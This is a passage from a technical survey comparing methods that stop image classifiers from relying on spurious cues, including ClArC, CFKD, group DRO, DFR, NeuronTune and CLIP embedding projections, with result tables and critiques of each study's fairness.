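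They also replaced the teacher with one that answered at random. On Squares, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while a human teacher improved it. The benefit therefore comes from the teacher's judgments and not just from more images.

CFKD needs no group labels, even for validation. To choose when to stop fine-tuning, it uses the share of counterfactuals that the teacher labels as real class changes. This share should rise as the classifier stops relying on the cue.

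### Results with true group labels

In the main comparison, Delzer and Bender gave the correct group labels to every method except CFKD. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last row is a simple average across the nine datasets, a figure they don't report.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
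| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
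| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average | 22% | 48% | 36% | 48% | 61% | 63% |

RR-ClArC beats group DRO on seven datasets, ties on one and loses on one. P-ClArC wins on four, loses on four and ties on one. Both methods get their concept vectors in the same way, so whether a method beats group DRO also depends on how it uses the vector.

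None of the methods works well by the standards of earlier sections. With two classes, random guessing would get about 50% in every group. The averages for group DRO and P-ClArC are slightly below that, and CFKD's is only 13 points above it. These classifiers still do better than guessing overall, because they are more accurate on the other groups.

Average group accuracy gives a similar ranking, with 69% for DFR, 71% for group DRO, 75% for P-ClArC, 79% for RR-ClArC and 84% for CFKD. On symmetric Squares, group DRO and RR-ClArC have similar worst-group accuracies, but average group accuracy is 61.3% for group DRO and 79.6% for RR-ClArC. Group DRO got more of the minority images right by misclassifying many of the majority images.

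RR-ClArC may benefit from the structure of the asymmetric datasets. Computing a CAV requires images with and without the cue from the same class. In the asymmetric datasets, one class has 200 training images of each kind, so the CAV can be computed without relying on the eight minority images. In the symmetric datasets, each class has 392 images of one kind and eight of the other. RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy more in the asymmetric versions of Squares, Smiling and Blond than in the symmetric versions, but much less in the asymmetric version of Camelyon17.

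Asymmetric Camelyon17 is an exception to the overall pattern, because group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy there, 20.7 points above RR-ClArC, and CFKD does worse than no correction. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's generated images and found no obvious fault. However, someone without training in pathology can't easily tell whether a generated piece of tissue is realistic or which class it belongs to. If CFKD fails on a medical dataset, its user may have no clear way to fix the problem.

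Group DRO failed on symmetric Smiling, where worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. DFR did best on Follicles, the only dataset where it had more than eight training images from the smallest group. But the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, and four of the five methods tie at 66.7%, so this result can't be used to rank them.

### Choosing settings with two validation images

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image can change average group accuracy on the validation set by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender used this average to choose the settings and the number of epochs for every method except CFKD.

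This is a bigger problem for the ClArC methods than for robust training. DFR had no extra settings to choose, and the search for group DRO mainly covered five strengths of weight decay. The search for P-ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the CAV, two kinds of CAV and several ways to summarize the activations. RR-ClArC also needs a value for λ, and the values tried ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one classifies the two validation images correctly by luck.

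The best position for the projection was hard to predict. On Squares, it was immediately after the first layer, which makes sense for a cue as simple as brightness. On asymmetric Blond, test accuracy was highest at position 6, but position 1 did best on the validation images. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model had an average group accuracy of 76.6%. An otherwise identical model with the covariance-based CAV would have reached 81.1%.

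Delzer and Bender trained one biased classifier per dataset and report no standard errors. RR-ClArC's lead over group DRO is consistent enough that luck on one or two datasets can't explain it. The size of that lead is much less certain, and so is the two-point difference between RR-ClArC and CFKD.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

The ClArC methods, group DRO and DFR all need group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy groups images by how the classifier reached its prediction:

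1. For every image, compute a heatmap of how much each part contributed to the prediction. The method they used passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs get shares of 4 and 2.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are, and connect each one to its nearest neighbors in a graph.
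3. Use the graph to represent each heatmap by a few numbers, so that connected heatmaps end up close together.
4. Look for clusters, and decide which ones correspond to a spurious cue.

If some predictions depend on a watermark and others on the mouth, the heatmaps should form two clusters. The heatmaps can come from the network's inner layers as well as the pixels, which helps when two cues overlap in the image.

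SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The labels for Squares were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with opaque watermarks, but only 20% of them belonged there. It failed on asymmetric Smiling and, for one of the two classes, on symmetric Camelyon17. It also failed on both versions of Blond, where gender was the cue. Gender affects many parts of a face, and the heatmaps tended to cluster by background color instead. A black bar across a few Camelyon17 images drew attention away from the color cast.

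Even the successful cases took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They also knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed when SpRAy labels replaced the true ones. CFKD's results stay the same because it doesn't use either.

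| Dataset | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 50.3% → 49.0% | 4.8% → 5.0% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 53.6% → 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 58.8% → 56.0% | 50.0% → 45.2% | 63.0% → 32.2% | 81.0% → 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 4.8% → 40.8% | 34.1% → 18.8% | 27.6% → 34.6% | 32.6% → 12.6% | 51.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.6% → 38.6% | 60.5% → 57.5% | 65.3% → 32.2% | 54.9% → 34.7% | 36.2% |
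| Follicles | 66.7% → 59.3% | 70.8% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Average | 51% → 49% | 44% → 39% | 52% → 41% | 58% → 48% | 64% |

RR-ClArC loses its advantage over group DRO, and both now average about 48%. Its advantage in the main comparison therefore depends on accurate group labels, at least for these five datasets. This is a practical weakness, because someone who has to find the cue by inspecting the model is unlikely to have such labels.

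The Squares results also give a rough idea of how much chance matters. The SpRAy labels for Squares are nearly identical to the true ones, yet switching to them raised RR-ClArC by 21.6 points on the symmetric version and lowered P-ClArC by 30.8 on the asymmetric one. Group DRO changed by less than three points on both. On symmetric Smiling, however, group DRO gained 36 points with much worse labels, which is hard to explain except by luck in choosing the model.

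Mislabelled validation images can do more harm than a poor CAV. On symmetric Smiling, Delzer and Bender looked at the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation results under SpRAy labels. One would have done about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, but it ranked only twelfth in validation.

### How fair the comparison is

DFR was at a disadvantage in this study. It works best with held-out images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data. On the eight smaller datasets, this left DFR only 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. With the loss close to zero, DFR had little to change. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, which fits with DFR's much better result there.

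Giving DFR held-out images would not have been simple either, because with ten images in a minority group, any that go to DFR have to come from training or validation. The study is therefore a reasonable test of DFR with very little data, but it provides little evidence about the version that reached 92.9% on Waterbirds.

Group DRO faced a similar problem. Sagawa and colleagues use it from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already been through ordinary training and had usually memorized the minority images. They did this to give every method the same starting point, and they used strong weight decay. But they may have underestimated group DRO because they didn't also test it from the start of training.

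CFKD, by contrast, had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the same dataset. In their 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues accept that such a teacher is unsuitable for real use. The balanced data would not normally exist, and if they did, one should train the classifier on them directly.

A human expert could replace the teacher, but would have to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. That makes 4,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 group labels for the other methods. The advantage is that the expert wouldn't need to know the cue in advance. Bender and colleagues suggest saving time by letting the expert accept or reject whole clusters of similar changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also uses a pre-clustered teacher.

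The study is also not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender co-developed the method. Bender and Delzer also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, which compares the same five methods on Follicles and on symmetric versions of the other four collections. Of that paper's 25 average group accuracies for corrected models, 20 are identical to those in the later study, so the two papers probably share most of their runs. The comparison between RR-ClArC and group DRO is more independent, because neither researcher co-wrote the original ClArC papers.

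Finally, the networks were trained on 800 images, or about 1,200 for Follicles, without the ImageNet pretraining that helped DFR so much on Waterbirds. Bender and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining on symmetric Camelyon17 by fitting a linear classifier to features from UNI, a large pretrained pathology model. Average group accuracy was 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD, compared with 71.9% and 78.7% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore reduced CFKD's lead from 6.8 points to 1.6. They did not run RR-ClArC or group DRO on UNI, but RR-ClArC's lead might shrink in the same way.

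## Suppressing neurons and learned features without group labels

RR-ClArC lost its lead over group DRO when its group labels came from clustered heatmaps. A repair that needs no group labels would avoid this problem. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) is one such repair, and it uses the model's mistakes to find the neurons affected by the spurious cue.

### How NeuronTune chooses neurons

NeuronTune edits the last hidden layer and treats each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features as a neuron. The method starts from an ERM model and a set of held-out images with class labels:

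1. Run the held-out images through the network. Record the size of every neuron's activation and whether each prediction was correct.
2. For each neuron i and class y, compute a spuriousness score, δ = (median activation among misclassified images of class y) − (median activation among correctly classified images of class y).
3. Select every neuron whose score is above zero for at least one class.
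4. Set the selected neurons to zero and retrain the last layer on training images, with equal numbers from each class. The feature extractor stays fixed.
5. Repeat, because the errors change as the last layer changes. Keep the version of the model whose scores have the largest total size, ignoring signs.

Suppose most of the waterbirds that the model misclassifies are on land. A neuron that responds to trees might have a median activation of 0.9 among misclassified waterbirds and 0.2 among correctly classified ones. Its score is the difference, 0.7, so NeuronTune suppresses it. A neuron that responds to webbed feet might have medians of 0.3 and 0.8, which gives it a score of −0.5 for waterbirds.

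A neuron that responds to water also scores below zero for waterbirds, because correctly classified waterbirds are mostly on water. But the model often misclassifies landbirds on water, so the same neuron scores above zero for landbirds. This is why a positive score for one class is enough. Among the highest-scoring neurons, Zheng and colleagues found mainly water backgrounds for landbirds and land backgrounds for waterbirds.

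### The theory behind the score

Zheng and colleagues analyze a linear model whose input has a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part agrees with the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Let sᵢ be the strength with which neuron i follows the spurious part. They show that

δᵢ ≈ −2μsᵢ

where μ is the average size of the label signal. The spurious part adds about μsᵢ to the neuron's typical activation when the usual pairing holds and subtracts the same amount when it breaks. The score is the difference between the two. A positive score therefore identifies a neuron that is more active when the pairing breaks.

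The derivation assumes that most misclassified examples within a class break the usual pairing, which isn't always true. Most of the waterbirds that JTT's first model misclassified on Waterbirds were on water, their usual background.

The NeuronTune paper also proves that the method moves the model closer to an unbiased one. Surprisingly, in the proof it does this by raising the weight on the core part while leaving the spurious weight unchanged. For example, if p is 0.95 and the core part is ten times as noisy as the spurious part, ERM gives the spurious part a weight of 0.82 and the core part 0.18. The ideal weights are 0 for the spurious part and 1 for the core part. NeuronTune keeps the spurious weight at 0.82 and raises the core weight to about the same value.

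The proof also assumes that every neuron follows the core and spurious parts about equally. If that were true, ERM's two weights would have been about equal from the start, but they were 0.82 and 0.18. The experiments are better evidence for NeuronTune than this theorem is.

### NeuronTune compared with robust training

The table shows worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50. The group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, because Zheng and colleagues don't include that method in their comparison.

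| Method | Human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, retrained on validation images | None | 92.5% | 87.3% |

The last version uses half the validation set to score the neurons and the other half to retrain the last layer. It matches DFR on both datasets, and its 1.6-point gap to group DRO on CelebA is within sampling error. CoBalT scores higher on CelebA, at 89.2%, and also uses no human group labels.

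Much of the gain over ERM could come from the retraining, so Zheng and colleagues also retrained the last layer the same way without suppressing any neurons. That gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so suppression added 9.5 points on Waterbirds and 29.2 on CelebA.

The Waterbirds results benefit from a validation set with evenly split backgrounds. Retraining on equal numbers from each class in that set gives all four groups equal weight, much as DFR does, but without using group labels. The 92.5% is therefore weak evidence for suppression. The 87.3% on CelebA is more convincing, because CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set and the same retraining without suppression reached only 73.0%.

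Held-out images also matter for finding the neurons. Scoring neurons on training images lowered worst-group accuracy to 78.0% on Waterbirds, worse than retraining without suppression, and to 58.5% on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized its training images. A model that classifies nearly all of its training images correctly also makes few errors to compare.

NeuronTune depends much less on group labels for tuning than JTT does. When Zheng and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the worse class instead of the worst group, JTT fell to 52.3% on CelebA, while NeuronTune reached 83.0%.

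Suppression has to be complete. On CelebA, multiplying the selected activations by 0.2 instead of zero gave 71.5%, slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. The last layer can undo this reduction by making the corresponding weights five times larger.

### Gradient probes on concept decompositions

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for combinations of neurons that represent a spurious concept, then subtract them whenever the model classifies an image, without changing any of the model's weights.

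To find these combinations, they take the images that the model assigns to one class and cut them into patches. The patches' activations at the last hidden layer form a matrix A, with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates it as

A ≈ UWᵀ

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a patch contains. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class on Waterbirds and CelebA. One might correspond to bamboo and another to open sea. Since the amounts can't be negative, NMF has to build up each patch by adding concepts together.

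The next task is to tell the spurious concepts from the others. For the waterbird class, it works as follows:

1. Collect the false negatives (waterbirds classified as landbirds) and the false positives (landbirds classified as waterbirds) in a held-out set with class labels.
2. For each error, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations a, and replace a with a′ = a − d∇L. The step size d is a fixed number. This moves the activations in a direction that should correct the prediction.
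3. Compute the amount of each concept in a and in a′. A concept is active if its amount is above zero.
4. Among the false negatives, take the share of images where the step switches the concept on, minus the share where it switches it off. Among the false positives, subtract the other way round. The average of the two results is the concept's bias score.

If the step switched "sea" on in 70% of the false negatives and off in 60% of the false positives, and never did the opposite, "sea" would score 0.65. Features of the bird itself should score lower, because a misclassified waterbird already has them and a misclassified landbird already lacks them, which leaves less for the step to switch on or off.

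Vitry and colleagues treat every concept with a score above 0.55 as spurious. They checked this threshold on Waterbirds with masks that separate the birds from their backgrounds, then reused it on CelebA. To suppress a concept, they multiply its vector by the amount of the concept in the image, subtract the result from the activations, and rescale the activations to their original length.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA. The random results on CelebA varied so much between runs that they provide only weak evidence that the ranking mattered.

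Both results are far below those of robust training with Group DRO, which scores 27.6 points higher on Waterbirds and 35.1 points higher on CelebA. The network may explain part of the Waterbirds gap, since Vitry and colleagues used a ResNet-18 there. But even an unrepaired ResNet-50 reached 72.6% in the NeuronTune comparison.

Vitry and colleagues attribute the gap to their strict conditions, with no group labels and no retraining. The ban on retraining probably widens the gap more than the lack of group labels, because NeuronTune also works without group labels and does far better. It is also hard to see who would benefit from the ban, since anyone who can edit the activations just before the last layer can usually replace that layer too, and the held-out images with class labels are enough to retrain it.

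### Splitting CLIP embeddings into 50 concepts

A similar decomposition works on CLIP, where text can help identify the concepts. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the 512-dimensional image embeddings of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, into 50 concepts.

Singular value decomposition first finds the 50 directions that account for most of the variation between images. These directions rarely have a clear meaning, because any rotation of them describes the same 50-dimensional space equally well. Varimax then picks the rotation in which each image depends strongly on a few concepts and hardly at all on the rest. For example, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lie on a single axis. Rotating the axes by 45° would give both images nonzero coordinates on both axes, so Varimax keeps the original axes.

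Zhao and colleagues found the spurious concepts on Waterbirds by comparing each concept with descriptions they wrote, which combine a type of bird with a background. They counted a concept as spurious if its best matches shared a background but named different birds. They then set the amount of each spurious concept to zero in every image, rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining concepts, and ran the usual zero-shot classifier. This needs no group labels, but the user has to know that the background is the problem.

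| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% | 74.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 74.9% |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 75.1% |

Almost all of the 22.6-point gain on Waterbirds comes from removing the background concepts. On CelebA, removing concepts added only 0.2 points. The cue in that test was eyeglasses rather than gender, so the results are not comparable with other CelebA results.

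The Waterbirds gain may also be less precise than it looks. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for the dataset, which is the size of the training set. If they measured accuracy on those images, the worst group could be the 56 waterbirds on land, and its accuracy would have a sampling error of more than 6 points.

Varimax provably recovers the true concepts if, among other conditions, the concepts occur independently of each other. This condition fails when a dataset has a spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds, where certain kinds of bird and background tend to occur together. The method still worked on Waterbirds, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will work on such datasets.

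### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Fifty concepts may be too few to separate every cue from the class, and a sparse autoencoder offers many more. This network rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned feature directions, and its training penalizes or limits the number of features active at once. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained one for each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/32, turning each layer's 768 activations into 49,152 features. These features are much finer units than the attention heads that other researchers ablate.

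The method finds the spurious features in a layer by comparing each feature's average activation on images with and without the spurious cue. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it sets the feature to zero. This requires labels for the spurious attribute on the training images. The threshold is chosen by group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels there too, so the method needs about as many labels as group DRO.

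The gains were small. In the best layer for each dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA. Given the test group sizes, this means 14 more correct answers among 642 birds and six more among 180 people. The CelebA task also reversed the usual setup, with gender as the class and blond hair as the cue.

When Joseph and colleagues then allowed accuracy on the other groups to drop by up to 4%, their best results rose to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is still below the 38.1% that Zhao and colleagues measured for ViT-B/32 before any repair, which shows how much zero-shot baselines differ between studies.

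One reason for the small gains may be that few features affect CLIP's output in a precise way. Joseph and colleagues set individual features in the last layer to a very high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Only 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested, or 11%, had a strong and focused effect. Some of the others had almost no effect, and some changed the probabilities of hundreds of words.

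### When a neuron represents several concepts

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts. Suppressing one can therefore remove information about the bird as well as the background, as projection can.

Joseph and colleagues saw the effect of this when they applied their selection rule to CLIP's own neurons instead of the learned features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds didn't improve in any layer, and the largest gain on CelebA was 1.1 points. The images that most activated the selected neurons had no single theme, whereas those for the learned features clearly showed blond hair or a type of background.

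Zheng and colleagues accept that most neurons in a ResNet-50 also mix core and spurious information. NeuronTune probably still works because other neurons contain much of the same information about the bird, and the retrained last layer can use them instead. A method with ten concepts per class and no retraining is less able to replace the core information it loses when it suppresses a concept.

Choosing different directions doesn't necessarily separate spurious features from other information. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that the directions of greatest variation usually still contain spurious features. An autoencoder separated them better, but training it required group labels.

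### When the suppressed feature carries class information

Even a direction that matches the cue well can contain information about the class. Vitry and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits whose color matched the class in 95% of the training images. It found concepts that corresponded to the colors, but suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out set. They suggest that the network had mixed color with shape, so removing color also removed some information about shape. Random suppression lowered accuracy even more.

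On CelebA, the highest-ranked concepts included hair, lips and eye make-up, and none correlated strongly with gender. One concept that the method marked as spurious for the blond class mostly showed long blond hair. Removing it might reduce the influence of hair length, which is related to gender, but could also remove information about hair color, which defines the class.

The ranking rules can also select features that define the class. A landbird with a hooked beak might be misclassified because it looks like a seabird. If this happened often, a neuron that responds to hooked beaks would have a positive NeuronTune score for landbirds, and the method would suppress it for both classes.

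Suppression can also harm a model that doesn't need repair. When Vitry and colleagues trained a network on digits whose color was unrelated to their class, their method still marked an average of one or two concepts as spurious. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one held-out set and to 75.5% with another. Without group labels, a user would have trouble telling this case from a successful repair.

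The problem is worse when a dataset has several cues. In UrbanCars, a dataset of car images, both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found that the CLIP text directions for these two cues had a cosine similarity of 0.58. A linear classifier trained on unedited CLIP features reached 38.7% accuracy on the worst group. After a method called PRISM edited the features to remove both cues, using correct descriptions of them, a newly trained classifier reached only 17.7%. They suggest that the edits removed information about the cars but left enough of each cue for the classifier to use.

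A person could check each feature before suppressing it, but the usual check, looking at the images that activate the feature most, can miss the cue. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognize shapes in images where squares were usually on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no obvious pattern in their position. Among six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, which revealed that the network was using position.

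They used this observation to develop a repair method called MID, which selects images instead of neurons. It collects training images with scores near zero, clusters them by their features, and retrains the last layer on balanced data from the clusters. Worst-group accuracy reached 87.8% on Waterbirds and 85.5% on CelebA without group labels, although a person had to inspect the clusters. On CelebA, one of the three clusters consisted of blond people with short hair and other features associated with men.

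## Projecting text directions out of CLIP

Most of the repairs described so far need images to locate the spurious cue, but with CLIP, a user who already knows the cue can describe it in words. Chuang and colleagues turn such descriptions into a projection that needs no images, labels or training.

### From prompts to a projection

For Waterbirds, they wrote eight descriptions of backgrounds, such as "This is a water background" and "This is a picture of a forest". The embeddings of these prompts form the columns of a matrix A, which gives the projection

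P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The identity matrix I leaves a vector x unchanged. The other term gives the part of x that is a linear combination of the eight embeddings, and P₀ subtracts it. For a single prompt whose embedding v has length one, P₀x = x − (v·x)v.

When there are several prompts, the factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between their embeddings. Suppose two prompts have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the vector to project is (1, 1, 1). P₀ turns it into (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either prompt. Subtracting the component along each prompt separately would count their shared part twice and give (−0.84, −0.12, 1).

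Chuang and colleagues apply P₀ only to the class descriptions, "This is a picture of a landbird" and "This is a picture of a waterbird", so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

The method depends on how well the prompts capture the background. A few prompts may miss part of it. The embedding of "ocean" may also contain information about seabirds, in which case the projection removes class information too, as it does with any concept direction that overlaps with the class.

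### Calibrating the projection with pairs of prompts

To estimate the background directions better, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of prompts that describe the same bird in different places. One pair is "This is a picture of a landbird in the forest" and "This is a picture of a landbird in the ocean". After a good projection, the two embeddings should be nearly the same, because only the background differs. They therefore look for the matrix P that minimizes

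‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection. The second penalizes any difference that remains between the embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ of a pair. S is the set of pairs, |S| is their number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

P (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ) = P₀

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

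P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ. Suppose there is only one pair, and its two embeddings have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.98, so their difference has a squared length of 0.04. With λ = 1,000, the value that Chuang and colleagues use, the bracket multiplies the component along the difference by 1 + 1,000 × 0.04 = 41, so its inverse divides that component by 41. A component of 0.82 becomes 0.02, and anything perpendicular to the difference stays the same. P₀ then removes the eight background prompts as before.

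With more pairs, the shrinkage depends on whether their differences point in the same direction. Twenty pairs with the same difference would again give a factor of 41. If the twenty differences were perpendicular to each other, each would get a twentieth of the weight, and the factor would be 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3.

This resembles fitting a CAV within one class, because subtracting one landbird sentence from another should cancel out the landbird. Even so, when Chuang and colleagues left the class names out of the pairs, worst-group accuracy for a CLIP ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. Apparently, the same background changes a text embedding differently depending on what else the sentence mentions.

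### Results for the two projections

Chuang and colleagues compared the projections with methods that train on CLIP's image embeddings. They took the figures for the trained methods from *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022). The table shows worst-group accuracy for two CLIP models.

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
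|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 45.3% | 72.8% | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| Plain projection | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 82.2% |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 65.9% | 28.3% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| DFR, subsampling | 51.9% | 76.3% | 63.9% | 76.9% |
| DFR, upsampling | 65.9% | 83.7% | 51.3% | 89.6% |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.0% |

The plain projection helps on Waterbirds but lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA for both models. With calibration, it outperforms zero-shot classification in all four cases, but the size of the improvement on ViT-L/14 is uncertain. The plain projection has the same worst-group and average accuracy (61.4% and 86.4%) for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds as for ResNet-50 on CelebA, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

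The calibrated projection also does better than an ordinary linear classifier in every case, probably because it never uses the skewed training images. But it is 18.1 points below the contrastive adapter on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, and 8 to 10 points below it in the other three cases.

Changing λ had only a small effect. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 increased ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%. In the example with one pair, λ = 200 already divides the component by 9, so a larger λ can remove little more.

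### Why DFR scores so low here

DFR reached 51.9% with ViT-L/14, compared with 92.9% with an ordinary ResNet-50, mainly because Zhang and Ré replaced the true group labels with CLIP's zero-shot predictions. The groups that DFR balanced therefore included misassigned images. As with Concept DRO's pseudo-labels, even a low error rate can fill the smallest group with the wrong images. Upsampling reached 65.9% with the same kind of labels, so subsampling probably made the problem worse by discarding most of the images.

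DFR did better on CelebA, perhaps because CLIP recognizes gender more reliably than backgrounds. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that three CLIP models predicted gender with 99% accuracy on generated pictures of people at work.

*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) reran DFR on ViT-L/14 and got 58.8% on Waterbirds with subsampling and 66.5% with upsampling. It also used CLIP's predictions of the background instead of true labels. None of these papers tests DFR on CLIP with true group labels, so their results can't show that projection is better than DFR.

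Other experiments suggest that true labels would help a lot. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) applied group DRO with true labels to a higher-resolution ViT-L/14. It trained only the projection layers that map the encoders' outputs into the shared space, which is similar to retraining a last layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.8%.

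### The contrastive adapter

The contrastive adapter also leaves CLIP itself unchanged. An adapter is a small network with two layers that turns an image embedding u into a new one:

f(u) = W₂ᵀσ(W₁ᵀu)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The classifier then compares f(u) with the class descriptions as usual. In the main experiments, the adapters had 0.1% to 0.3% as many parameters as the original model.

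Training an adapter with ERM can lower worst-group accuracy. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 60.8% but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 36.1%. They trace poor robustness to groups of the same class that lie far apart in CLIP's embedding space. For instance, waterbirds on land may lie closer to landbirds on land than to other waterbirds. ERM can reach a low average loss by moving most images towards the right class description, so it may leave a small group where it is.

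Zhang and Ré therefore add a contrastive loss that pulls together images of the same class that lie far apart and pushes apart images of different classes that lie close together. Training requires class labels but no group labels, although tuning uses group labels on validation images.

The adapter outperforms the calibrated projection, but unlike the projection, it can transform the embeddings nonlinearly and learns from several thousand labelled images. The comparison doesn't show which advantage matters more.

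### RoboShot

The calibrated projection still requires a user who knows the spurious attribute. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, get the attribute from a language model instead. Their method, RoboShot, projects the image embeddings rather than the class descriptions:

1. Prompt a language model for spurious differences between the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it might return "water background" and "land background".
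2. Embed both phrases, subtract one embedding from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a harmful direction v.
3. Prompt the language model for true differences between the classes, such as "long beak" and "short beak", and compute a helpful direction u in the same way.
4. Project every harmful direction out of the image embedding.
5. Add the embedding's component along each helpful direction back to it, which doubles that component.

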